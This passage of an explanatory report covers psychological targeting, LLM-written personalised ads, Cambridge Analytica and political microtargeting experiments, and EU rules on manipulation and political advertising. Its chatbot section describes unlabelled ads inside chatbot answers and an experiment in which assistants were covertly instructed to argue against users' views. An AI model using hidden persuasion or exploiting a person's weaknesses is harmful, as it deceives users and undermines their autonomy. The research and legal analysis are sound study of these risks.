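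A later review, *The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting* (Perla, Maran and colleagues, 2026), pooled 41 studies and found that digital traces predict only about 5% of the variation in personality, about as weak a link as that between digital twins' answers and real people's. Matched messages had negligible effects on behaviour, and once the review allowed for flaws in the studies, the combined effect of predicting personality and matching messages to it approached zero. Another later review, *How persuasive is personalized advertising?* (Yeo, Chu and Li, 2025), covered 53 experiments on personalised advertising in general and found a small advantage for personalised ads, according to Randhawa's *Personalised ads slightly more effective, says study*. The two reviews are compatible, because an advertisement can be personalised without any guess about personality, for example by showing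 Ben the shoes he looked at yesterday.

### Advertisements written by language models

Matz and colleagues had to write their advertisements by hand. A language model can write one for each person at almost no cost, and in survey experiments published in 2024, psychologists tested whether ChatGPT's advertisements worked. One prompt asked for an iPhone advertisement aimed at someone "extraverted and enthusiastic". Of 33 comparisons across products, health and politics, 20 showed a significant advantage for messages matched to the reader. People who saw an advertisement for a weekend in Rome written for their personality said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who saw a general one. The same approach had no significant effect for Nike trainers, and none of the experiments involved actual purchases.

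A test with live advertisements was less encouraging for advertisers. In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues had three language models write advertisements for a travel article, aimed at women, men, people aged 18 to 24 and people over 55. Some versions imitated the group's way of speaking, some used themes associated with the group, and some stressed the parts of the article likely to interest it. The team ran the best versions on Meta's platforms in Britain, along with a general advertisement and a picture without text.

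Personalisation did not significantly raise the share of people who liked, shared, saved or commented. Among the over-55s, the version that imitated their way of speaking did worse than the general text (14% compared with 19%). Men, women and young adults all preferred the general advertisement in a separate survey of 800 people.

Each version reached only about 500 to 800 people, too few to rule out a modest benefit. The test used Meta's A/B tool, which has the problem described above, and language models that newer ones have since replaced. It also matched advertisements to broad groups. A version written from one person's own purchases might do better, but none of these experiments tried that. The wording did change who saw the advertisement. With no targeting, text written for women cut men's share of the audience from 63% to 54%.

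With chatbots, advertisers can make the advertisement part of the answer. Brian Tang and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported an experiment in 2024 in which 179 people used chatbots with no advertisements, labelled ones or unlabelled ones. Participants had trouble spotting the advertisements and rated answers with unlabelled ones more highly. Once they learned what the chatbot was doing, they called it manipulative.

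### What makes influence manipulative

Those participants were using the word in roughly the sense that Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum gave it in *Online Manipulation* (2019), probably the leading account for digital technology. Their argument goes like this:

1. People are autonomous when they can weigh their options and act for reasons they recognise as their own.
2. Persuasion gives someone reasons, and coercion takes away their acceptable alternatives. In both cases they can see what is happening to them.
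3. Hidden influence is different. People who are unaware of it, and could not easily become aware of it, cannot take it into account when they decide.
4. The usual way to influence someone covertly is to find and exploit a weakness in how they decide. It may be a bias that everyone shares, or a fear, an addiction or a money problem of their own.
5. Whoever does this deliberately takes over part of the decision. That wrongs the person even if they lose nothing by it.

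Individual-level models matter most for the fourth step. A television advertiser can exploit weaknesses that most viewers share, but an advertiser with an individual-level model can identify a weakness that only some people have, and when they have it.

Critics dispute the third step, because some manipulation is visible. A mother who says "Don't worry about me, I'll spend Christmas alone" is manipulating her son, and he knows it. Experiments also suggest that advertising can influence people who know it is targeted. In one of the ChatGPT studies, researchers told some participants that a machine had written the advertisements to suit particular personalities, and the participants still preferred the matching ones about as much as before. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports a similar result for political advertisements. A defender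 of Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum could reply that the important part stays hidden, because a general warning doesn't tell people how the message is working on them.

The account can also seem too broad. People know that an advertisement is meant to sell them something, but few know why it was shown to them. *SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023) distinguishes these as secrecy of intent and secrecy of means. If secrecy of means were enough, an umbrella advertisement shown because rain is forecast would be manipulative. The definition therefore has to require the weakness in the fourth step, not just treat it as the usual method.

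On other accounts, manipulation need not be hidden. Cass Sunstein considers influence manipulative to the extent that it fails to engage people's capacity for reflection. This definition covers the mother at Christmas, but also much harmless advertising, since a photograph of a beach doesn't engage much reflection either. Michael Klenk argues that manipulators are careless, in that they choose whatever means will work without caring whether it helps the other person see good reasons. His account fits automated advertising, where a system may learn to target lonely people without anyone intending it. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account fits such cases less well because it requires a deliberate act. But most advertising that companies optimise for sales may be careless in Klenk's sense.

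Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues list properties that can make influence wrong, rather than defining manipulation. These include secrecy, harm, lack of consent, bypassing a person's reason, invading privacy and serving somebody else's interests. They also give exceptions, such as a robot that helps stroke patients with their exercises and may benefit them by hiding their progress. People can use the list to make clear which objection they are raising to a particular advertisement, but it cannot settle the dispute.

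### Four advertisements

The first case is a reminder to Anna, the regular customer, that her usual shoes are back in stock. It tells her something true and relevant, and no serious account of manipulation would include it. She would probably have bought the shoes anyway, so the advertiser mostly wasted the half franc it spent on the reminder.

The "Don't lose your discount" banner is harder to classify. Its words are true and openly displayed, but under a targeting rule like Bauer and colleagues', a visitor would see them because a model had predicted from their browser and device that they are unusually afraid of losses. On Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account that is manipulation, since the choice of wording is hidden and exploits a bias. It is very mild, because the visitor gets the same discount as everyone else and shops have long used such phrases. Whether we call it manipulation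 matters less than the fact that the same procedure would work with a more dangerous weakness.

Suppose a betting company has a model that predicts which former gamblers are close to a relapse, and sends one of them a free bet on a Friday night. Matz and colleagues themselves warned that someone could aim casino advertisements at people with traits linked to problem gambling. The offer is honest and obviously an advertisement, but the company hides why he received it. Telling him "You are getting this because you seem likely to relapse" would hardly make it more acceptable. The main wrong is using his addiction against him, though hiding the method also makes it harder for him to defend himself. On both Sunstein's and Klenk's accounts, this judgment does not depend on the secrecy.

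A company that targets by uplift would pass over a man who is going to bet tonight anyway, because his uplift is near zero, and choose one who would bet only if he saw the advertisement. The uplift score also cannot show why an advertisement works. Ben's ten points might come from learning that the shop stocks his size, or from a message that reached him on an evening when he tends to overspend. An advertiser who looks only at the score will treat both cases the same.

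Finally, a beauty company might show a 15-year-old an advertisement for concealer just after she has posted that she feels ugly. The wording could be identical to what adults see on a bus shelter, so all of the added influence comes from the timing. She doesn't know that the company chose the moment, and the timing uses a passing insecurity to benefit the company. A helpline could use the same prediction to offer her someone to talk to. Matz and colleagues suggest something similar, directing people with early signs of depression to professional advice. The helpline would not exploit her low mood, but it would still depend on a company having inferred her mood without asking, so the privacy objection applies to it too.

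### The Facebook Australia document

The last case is close to a real one. On 1 May 2017 *The Australian* reported on a leaked document in which Facebook's Australian office described its young users to one of the country's largest banks. According to the newspaper, Facebook said in the document that it could monitor posts and photos in real time to work out when young people felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless", and when they needed "a confidence boost". The document covered 6.4 million young Australians and New Zealanders, including 1.9 million at high school.

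Facebook called the article misleading. The company said it offered no tools for targeting people by their emotional state, and that the analysis was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves. It said the data were anonymous and aggregated and had never been used to target advertisements. It also admitted that the research had not gone through its review process.

The document and the reply can both be accurate, since a company can tell a client that it is able to detect moods without selling advertisements targeted by mood. Aggregating the data does not fully remove the worry, because a bank that knows on which evenings teenagers feel worst can buy advertising for those evenings without knowing anything about a particular teenager. But the leak contained no record of anyone timing an advertisement this way, so it provides no evidence of how such an advertisement would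 have affected sales or the teenagers.

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, went further in a 2025 memoir and in testimony to the US Senate. She said the company could tell when girls aged 13 to 17 had deleted a selfie, and used this to help advertisers show them beauty products at that moment. Meta rejected her testimony as false. Only the company's own ad delivery records could settle the dispute.

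## Political microtargeting: the record and the experiments

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), examined 42 computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents in its investigation of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. It worked out what data the company held and how it built its models, but could not tell which campaign advertisements had used those models. Researchers have since tested the company's premise that a message tailored to one voter persuades better than a single message sent to everyone. The measured gains range from none to large, partly because the experiments compared the tailored message with different alternatives.

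### What Cambridge Analytica obtained and sold

In late 2013 or early 2014, the company learned that researchers at the University of Cambridge could predict people's personalities from the Facebook pages they had liked. The company wanted to sell voter profiling and microtargeting to American campaigns, so it worked with Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the university who already had a Facebook app. Facebook was about to stop apps from collecting data on their users' friends, but it gave existing apps another year, which made Kogan's app valuable.

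According to *Opinion of the Commission*, written by Commissioner Noah Phillips for the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the partners paid Americans a few dollars in the summer of 2014 to answer a survey and let the app collect their Facebook data. Half of them refused at first, so the partners added a promise not to download "your name or any other identifiable information". The app still collected each user's Facebook ID, which leads to that person's profile. Between 250,000 and 270,000 Americans gave permission, and through them the app collected data on 50 to 65 million of their friends without asking those friends.

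Kogan had survey answers only from the people who used the app. He trained a model on their answers and likes, then used it to score their friends' personalities from likes alone. The partners matched the scores to American voter records, since the scores alone would have been of little use to a campaign. Cambridge Analytica and its British affiliate, SCL Elections, paid all the costs, more than $500,000. The FTC took these facts as true because Cambridge Analytica, by then bankrupt, did not contest them.

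Cambridge Analytica used the data to profile voters and target advertising. According to the ICO, one voter's record could combine a name, address and age with scores for how often the person voted and their probable party and personality. The company also estimated people's interest in subjects such as gay rights and the National Rifle Association, and used the scores to group similar people who might receive the same advertisement. It commissioned software to help campaigns canvass by phone, by email and on the doorstep.

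These scores predict what a person is like, but they don't estimate uplift. A campaign could learn from them that Anna was probably an anxious Republican, but not whether an advertisement about crime would change her vote.

### What the inquiries did and did not find

The ICO found little that was special about the company's modelling. The analysts mostly used free, widely available software and tested different kinds of model to find the combination that predicted best. The models had some success with people whose data had been used to train them, but the ICO thought they were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some employees were also sceptical, and worried that the company was telling the public it could do more than it could. Its marketing claimed more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults. The ICO thought this may have been an exaggeration, though it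 did find very large files, including roughly 500 consumer facts on each of 160 million people and Facebook likes for 30 million.

There is less evidence on how campaigns used Kogan's Facebook data. The ICO understood that political campaigns had used at least some of it, and suspected that the 2016 presidential campaign was among them. It could not determine from the digital evidence whether any specific part of a campaign had used the data, or which data it had used. It found signs that the company had applied similar personality models to data from the Republican National Committee.

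The ICO found that Cambridge Analytica was not involved in Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, beyond early enquiries about the membership data of UKIP, a party that campaigned to leave. It concluded that Kogan's data could not have been used in the campaign because the files he passed on covered American voters. AggregateIQ, a Canadian firm with close ties to SCL, placed advertisements for Vote Leave, the official Leave campaign, using Facebook's standard targeting tools. AggregateIQ is easy to confuse with Cambridge Analytica, and academic papers still list Vote Leave among Cambridge Analytica's campaigns.

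Many newspapers treated the ICO's letter as an acquittal. Byline Times (2020) objected that the letter was limited in scope, and that informed critics had never alleged the referendum link that newspapers said it disproved. In the letter, the ICO confirmed its earlier findings about the misuse of Facebook data.

Neither regulator tried to measure whether the advertising changed any votes, which would have required a randomised trial. The company's chief executive, Alexander Nix, and his colleagues told Kogan that clients had given "very positive feedback", but such feedback does not establish whether any votes changed.

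### Persuasion, tailoring and votes

Two quantities are easy to mix up:

persuasive effect = opinion after the message − opinion without any message

tailoring gain = opinion after the tailored message − opinion after an untailored one

Suppose people who see no message rate their support for a policy at 50 out of 100 on average. Those who read a good general message average 56, and those who read a version tailored to them with personal data average 57. The tailored message raises support by seven points, but only one of those points comes from using personal data.

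Whether that point matters in an election depends on how many voters see the message, whether they still hold the new opinion on polling day, and whether it affects their vote.

### Matching ready-made advertisements to voters

In 2022 Ben Tappin and colleagues tested whether campaigns gain by matching existing advertisements to voters' traits. According to MIT News' *Study*, they first showed more than 23,000 people either one of many video advertisements or only basic information about a policy. The policies were the US Citizenship Act of 2021, an immigration bill, and universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everybody. A model learned from the results which advertisement worked best on which kind of person, much as an uplift model learns from a shop's trial. Then more than 5,000 people saw the best advertisement overall, a random one, or the one the model chose for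 them, while a control group again got only the basic information.

Choosing each person's advertisement by a single trait, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everybody the advertisement that performed best overall. Using up to four traits brought no further gain. The benefit varied greatly between the two policies. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, note that random advertisements moved opinion on universal basic income, whereas only targeted advertisements clearly did so on immigration.

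This is the strongest evidence that tailoring works, because it compares tailored advertisements with the best untailored one rather than an average one. But it supports coarse targeting, and a campaign hardly needs a model of each individual to identify Republicans. A 70% gain can also be small in absolute terms. If the best single advertisement raises support by two points, the targeted one raises it by 3.4.

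Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, matched advertisements to personality instead. They ran four studies in Britain, one with 440 people and three with about 800 each. Participants rated how persuasive they found ten political advertisements, on a scale from 1 to 5, and took a short test of openness to experience. A language model scored how well each advertisement's text suited open people. The measure of mismatch was the distance between the two scores:

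mismatch = |openness of the person − openness of the advertisement|

Both scores are in standard deviations. In the first two studies, which used real Facebook advertisements, ratings were 0.07 to 0.08 points lower for each extra standard deviation of mismatch. The team then had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite advertisements in two versions, one for open people and one for less open people, and assigned the versions at random. The drop was 0.03 points with ChatGPT and 0.01 with GPT-3, though the GPT-3 result just missed statistical significance.

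Simchon and colleagues acknowledge that these effects are small but argue that they add up. In their simulation, moving from a typical mismatch to a perfect match would persuade 2,490 more people per 100,000, where "persuade" means that a person's rating of the advertisement crosses the middle of the scale. Nobody in the studies reported a changed opinion about a policy or party, so the figure should not be read as a number of votes. The team's later paper, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, describes the benefits of microtargeting as "well-established", which is a stronger claim than these results support.

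### Messages written for one reader

Choosing from a stock of advertisements limits how closely a campaign can fit a message to Anna. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, removed that limit by having GPT-4 write a message of about 200 words for each participant during the survey. The 8,587 participants fell into four groups:

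- a control group that got no persuasive message
- a group whose message drew on between one and nine of their real traits, such as age, religion and party
- a group whose message drew on traits they did not have
- a group whose message used no personal data, because GPT-4 had simply written the most persuasive case it could

The messages argued about digital privacy, sanctions on China, support for NATO and renewable energy. Averaged over the four issues, messages tailored with correct data moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points, those tailored with false data by 3.12 and general messages by 6.20. The average gap between the correctly tailored and general messages could be due to chance, but the general message did significantly better on China (11.94 against 7.29 points) and NATO. Tailoring messages to more traits made no reliable difference.

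Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have wrongly predicted what people with a given set of traits believe, or reduced them to stereotypes. A message based on the typical views of young Democrats may put off one who doesn't share them. When the psychologists Teeny and Matz warned against reading too much into the result, Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), and repeated that more capable models might do better. Their result applies to GPT-4 as of about 2023 and to one way of prompting it.

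Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also used GPT-4 in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. In May 2024 they ran one study on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another on politics in the classroom with 1,819. They used GPT-4 to challenge each person's existing view in one of four ways: a general message, a message tailored to the person's background, a six-turn conversation also tailored to that background, or a six-turn "motivational interview", which used questions about the person's own doubts instead of arguments.

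Most of these methods moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 points and had a similar effect on willingness to vote for a candidate with the matching position. The general message did about as well as the tailored message and the direct conversation. Motivational interviewing often did worst and had no significant effect on opinions about immigration. The studies were large enough to detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points between methods, so they rule out a large benefit from tailoring but not one of half a point.

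### Debates and conversations

The most widely quoted figure in favour of tailoring comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*. They had 820 Americans debate either another participant or GPT-4 online for about ten minutes, on one of 30 questions such as whether to keep the penny. In half of the set-ups, one side received the other's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics.

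When GPT-4 had access to this personal data, people who debated it had 81.7% higher odds (81.2% in the version published in 2025) of moving towards their opponent's view than people who debated another human. These are odds, so if a human opponent would succeed half the time, GPT-4 with the data would succeed about 65% of the time, not 81.7% more often.

The figure also combines the effect of personal data with the effect of using GPT-4 instead of a human, because the human opponents in the comparison had no such data. Without personal data, GPT-4 still had 21.3% higher odds than a human, though this difference could be due to chance. Dividing one ratio by the other (1.817 / 1.213) gives a tailoring gain of about 50% in the odds, which is large but rests on about 150 debates of each kind. Human debaters did no better when they received the same personal data. Salvi and colleagues also assigned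 participants a side to argue, and people may give up an assigned position more easily than one they already held.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger comparison, with 42,357 participants in the *Science* version and 76,977 in the preprint. British adults rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after discussing one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

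The team tried personalisation in three ways. They gave the model the person's initial opinion and their own explanation of it, they trained models on conversations that came with such data, and they built a second model that used the data to pick the most promising reply. The last two methods also used nine facts such as age, ideology and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no single method added more than one point. Other changes had larger effects:

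| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Personalisation | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Training for persuasion, open models | 2.32 |
| Training for persuasion, leading commercial models | 0.63 |

The training for persuasion worked by generating at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sending the one that a second model predicted would change the person's mind most. The second model was trained on how opinions had moved in 56,283 earlier conversations, and most of its benefit came without using a profile of the person. With this method, the persuasive effect of a small open model that could run on a laptop rose from about six points to nine, roughly the same as that of a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

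The number of factual claims seems to explain much of the difference in persuasiveness between methods. When the team told one version of GPT-4o to rely on information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. More psychological methods, such as appealing to a person's moral values, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A model can therefore harm voters by changing their minds with false claims, even if it has no profile of them.

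### Why the results differ

| Study | Tailored version compared with | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tappin and colleagues, 2023 | Best single advertisement | Support for a policy | Up to 70% better with one trait |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | GPT-4 message without personal data | Support for a policy | 4.83 against 6.20 points, no significant difference |
| Simchon and colleagues | Advertisements that suit the person less well | Rated persuasiveness | Small gain in three studies of four |
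| Salvi and colleagues | Human debaters | Agreement with opponent | 81.7% higher odds |
| Argyle and colleagues | GPT-4 message without personal data | Opinion on a policy | No detectable gain |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Same models without personal data | Opinion on an issue | 0.43 points better |

The results depend a good deal on what a targeted message is compared with. In Hackenburg and Margetts's data on NATO, messages using correct personal data moved opinion by 5.62 points, messages using false data by 0.96, and the general message by 8.37. A researcher who compared only the first two would have concluded that microtargeting works very well. Simchon and colleagues compared better and worse matches without including a general message, so their studies could not have shown whether one would do better. A campaign can always send a general message, so that is the right comparison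 for deciding whether personal data are worth having.

The studies disagree less than they seem to. A true gain of 0.43 points would have been too small for Argyle and colleagues to detect, and it is within the uncertainty of Hackenburg and Margetts's result.

The personal data were mostly limited. Digital twins built from demographic facts predicted individual answers little better than a model given no information about the person, so it is unsurprising that messages written from the same facts persuade little better than messages written without them. Tappin and colleagues avoided this problem by using thousands of people's responses to each advertisement instead of a language model's prediction of what a particular kind of person would find convincing.

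A profile collected in advance may add little in a conversation, because people reveal themselves as they talk. If Anna writes that she opposes a tax because her brother runs a small shop, a chatbot without her profile can still address that point. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive, respectively, than single messages. This fits the explanation, but it could also be because conversations contain more information. Argyle and colleagues found no such advantage in their six-turn exchanges.

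The choice of outcome measure also matters. Simchon and colleagues asked people to rate the advertisements, and they cite a correlation of 0.41 between such ratings and measures of attitudes or intentions. The two are related, but loosely enough that an advertisement could get better ratings without changing more minds. For this reason, *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), which studies chatbots that adapt to people's bodily signals, treats rated persuasiveness and actual opinion change as separate outcomes.

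### Newer models and longer personal histories

Work from 2026 leaves little doubt that newer models persuade well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, elite debaters who included four world champions, and a professional canvassing firm. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Tappin and colleagues (2026) measured actions as well as opinions in two experiments with 14,779 people. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But the researchers found no correlation between how much AI changed attitudes and how much it changed behaviour, so even the best evidence on opinions may be a poor guide to what people will do.

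There is much less new evidence on tailoring. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that had explicitly used personalisation. In the experiment described in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), every model writes personalised arguments and the control group reads neutral text, so the results can compare the models but cannot isolate the effect of personalisation. Velez and colleagues' November 2026 summary of microtargeting research cited only studies from 2023 and 2024. The tests that compare tailored with untailored messages therefore mostly concern GPT-4 and its contemporaries, and the newest models tested are GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. These tests cannot rule out that a 2026 model would make better use of the same facts.

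Longer personal histories could also change the result, because a chatbot that has talked with someone for a year has far more information about them than their age and party. *Tailored to you* (2026) compares personalisation based on chat memory with that based on a survey, but for personal advice rather than politics.

Velez and colleagues ran a field experiment with 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. They built a chatbot that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked participants who already used AI to bring a summary of their preferences from their old assistant. Participants used the new chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, the researchers secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue against each user's view of universal basic income (UBI) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants kept an ordinary chatbot,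 and at the end some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about UBI in a survey.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The effect of the hidden persuasion was barely distinguishable from zero. One reason is that the assistant seldom had a chance to bring up UBI, which it mentioned in about 3.4% of conversations. Even after the team added economic news and conversation starters to the home page, 40% of the users it was meant to persuade never saw a mention. But people who did see the argument also moved little, by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. A typical conversation contained about 54 words on UBI, compared with 212 when the persuasion was open. People who saw more mentions were no more persuaded.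 The effect may also have faded quickly, since it looked larger among people whose conversations had given the assistant an opening to raise UBI in the last 24 hours.

Users of the persuasive assistant were slightly more likely to find it biased and less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried this could lose users. A company could also push harder than Velez and colleagues did, for instance by training the model to persuade rather than just instructing it. But UBI was a favourable topic for persuasion, because few people have firm views on it and it fits easily into talk about money and jobs.

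All the groups had the same kind of assistant, with the same access to what users had told it, and only the instruction to persuade differed. The experiment therefore does not measure how much more persuasive an assistant becomes when it can draw on a user's personal history. To measure that, the team would have needed another group whose assistant argued the same case with its memory switched off.

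### From survey answers to votes

A survey experiment removes most of the obstacles a campaign faces. Participants are paid to read the message, no opponent answers it, and they usually report their opinion minutes later. In Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, more than half of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o had faded after a month. Between 36% and 42% remained, which is durable by the standards of political persuasion.

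Outside surveys, few people give a chatbot the chance to influence their vote. Velez and colleagues cite figures from the AI company Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, shortly before the American midterm elections. About 0.5% of US conversations with its chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting, and in about one in 10,000 the user asked for a voting recommendation.

Field experiments on older kinds of campaigning have found little effect on votes. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as canvassing, calls and mail. Their best estimate of the average effect on vote choice in American general elections was zero. Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) studied a digital advertising campaign against Trump in 2020, with about two million voters in five closely fought states. A randomly chosen group got no advertisements from the campaign,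 and the researchers used public records to check who had voted. The advertisements had no overall effect on turnout. They seem to have raised it by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among people who leaned towards Trump. The study could not measure whether anyone switched sides, because turnout records don't include vote choice, and it did not test whether tailored messages work better than untailored ones.

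Campaigns can also improve their advertising without data about individuals. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analysed 146 experiments in which American campaigns had tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. Some worked better than others by small but meaningful amounts, so a campaign gains something by testing several and sending everybody the best one.

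The number of votes a campaign could gain from tailoring depends heavily on which result is right. As a rough example, suppose 5,000 of a district's 100,000 voters talk to a campaign's chatbot, and an untailored conversation wins over 2% of them, or 100 votes. Hackenburg and colleagues' 0.43 points is about 5% of the effect of a basic persuasive conversation in their study, so tailoring would add five votes. With the 70% gain from Tappin and colleagues' 2023 study, it would add 70. Both figures assume that tailoring increases votes by the same percentage as it increases opinion change, which the petition experiments give reason to doubt. Either number could decide a near tie, but the campaign would gain more by getting another 5,000 people to talk to the chatbot.

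An individual-level model may be more useful for deciding whom to contact. AggregateIQ sorted voters by how persuadable they seemed, and a campaign that could find the few undecided voters would waste less money on the rest. The tailoring experiments cannot show how well that works, because the researchers randomly assigned messages to whoever had joined the study. A campaign would also struggle to improve its targeting with experience, since it cannot see how people voted.

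## Laws on manipulation and political targeting

European Union law restricts the personal data that campaigns can use to target voters online, and it bans some manipulative uses of AI. The United States leaves campaigns largely free to choose who sees which message, because its courts treat political messages as protected speech. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, European and American regulators punished companies mainly for how they had obtained and protected data, and none of the penalties was for persuading voters.

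### The AI Act's two bans

Since February 2025, the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has banned AI systems that exert two kinds of harmful influence. Both bans apply to anyone who sells or uses such a system, and violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

| | Article 5(1)(a): manipulation | Article 5(1)(b): exploitation |
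|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Uses signals below conscious awareness, purposefully manipulative techniques or deception | Exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Effect on behaviour | Materially distorts it, by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision | Materially distorts it |
| Result | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |

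A system breaks the law only if it meets every condition in a column and each condition plausibly leads to the next. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explain how the Commission interprets these conditions, but they do not bind the courts.

The Commission considers a technique manipulative if it is designed, or objectively aims, to undermine people's free choice. Such techniques typically exploit biases, psychological weaknesses or a person's circumstances, and are usually hidden, but the ban also covers influence that people notice but cannot resist. It applies even if nobody intended the manipulation, since a system can learn to manipulate from its training data. The ban is therefore wider than Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition, which requires manipulation to be hidden and deliberate.

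The effect on behaviour must be substantial. Authorities normally consider how an average member of the targeted group would react, an approach borrowed from consumer law. If a message is tailored too closely for this test to work, they may consider its effect on the individual recipient.

Article 5(1)(b) protects fewer people than its wording might suggest. A "specific social or economic situation" means belonging to a group such as an ethnic minority or people in extreme poverty, though temporary unemployment or heavy debt may also count. Using an algorithm to target desperate people in poor postcodes with advertisements for predatory loans could break the rule. Loneliness and grievances do not count because anyone can experience them, but the European Commission notes that exploiting them may still fall under Article 5(1)(a).

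The last condition, significant harm, excludes most advertising. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and authorities weigh how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The "Don't lose your discount" banner may exploit a bias, but a visitor who ends up with a cheaper pair of shoes has not suffered significant harm. The free bet sent to a former gambler on the verge of a relapse is much more likely to meet the condition, because he could lose his savings and his health. Article 5(1)(b) covers the girl shown the concealer advertisement because of her age. One such advertisement is unlikely to do enough damage, but hundreds timed to her low moods might. Manipulation below the threshold can still break consumer law, which does not require significant harm.

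### AI systems meant to influence votes

The AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if its intended use is to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. The Act does not ban such systems, but their developers must assess the risks, check the training data, document how the system works, keep logs and make human oversight possible.

Systems whose output voters never see directly, such as tools for organising a campaign's logistics, are exempt. The exemption covers software that plans the canvassers' route, but plainly not a chatbot that argues with Anna about immigration. It is less clear whether it covers a model that scores how persuadable Anna is and passes the score to a campaign manager. Anna never sees the score, but it may determine which advertisement she sees.

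None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU amendments to the Act that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this class of high-risk system, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The amendments left the two bans on manipulation in force. They also added bans on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These new bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

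### The EU regulation on political advertising

A separate law, Regulation 2024/900, governs political advertising and has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It covers advertising by or for politicians and parties, as well as other messages designed to influence an election, a referendum or legislation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024) does not regulate what the advertisements say. Its main restrictions concern the use of personal data online. As the law firm Osborne Clarke summarises them, a campaign may use personal data to target an online political advertisement only if:

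- the data were collected from the person concerned
- that person gave explicit consent, separately, to their use for political advertising
- the targeting involves no profiling with special categories of data

The third condition applies even to people who have consented. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone or predict their behaviour. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines the special categories, which include ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation. Campaigns also may not target anyone known to be at least a year below voting age.

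These conditions would have ruled out most of what Cambridge Analytica did online, because most of Kogan's data and the company's consumer files did not come from the voters themselves. The kind of targeting with the best evidence behind it is Tappin and colleagues' matching of advertisements to a single trait such as party. The third condition affects this too, because party preference is a political opinion.

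The restrictions also cover automated delivery, in which a platform's software decides who sees an advertisement. A platform can skew the audience without being asked to, as Meta did when it showed an untargeted advertisement written for women to fewer men. A campaign can still place an advertisement beside an article about crime if it uses no personal data. The regulation also does not stop a campaign from using a model to decide which doors to knock on, although the GDPR still applies.

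The law also does not cover the techniques that worked best in the chatbot experiments, such as telling the model to use facts and evidence, which requires no personal data. A campaign chatbot that has no data about its users would meet all three conditions on targeting, even if it made many claims of doubtful accuracy.

EU law requires every political advertisement to carry a label. The label and an accompanying notice must disclose who paid, how much, and whether the campaign used targeting. Publishers keep the notices for seven years. According to the European Parliament's *Greater transparency in paid political advertising*, the law also creates a public database of online political advertisements and bars sponsors based outside the EU from financing them in the three months before a vote.

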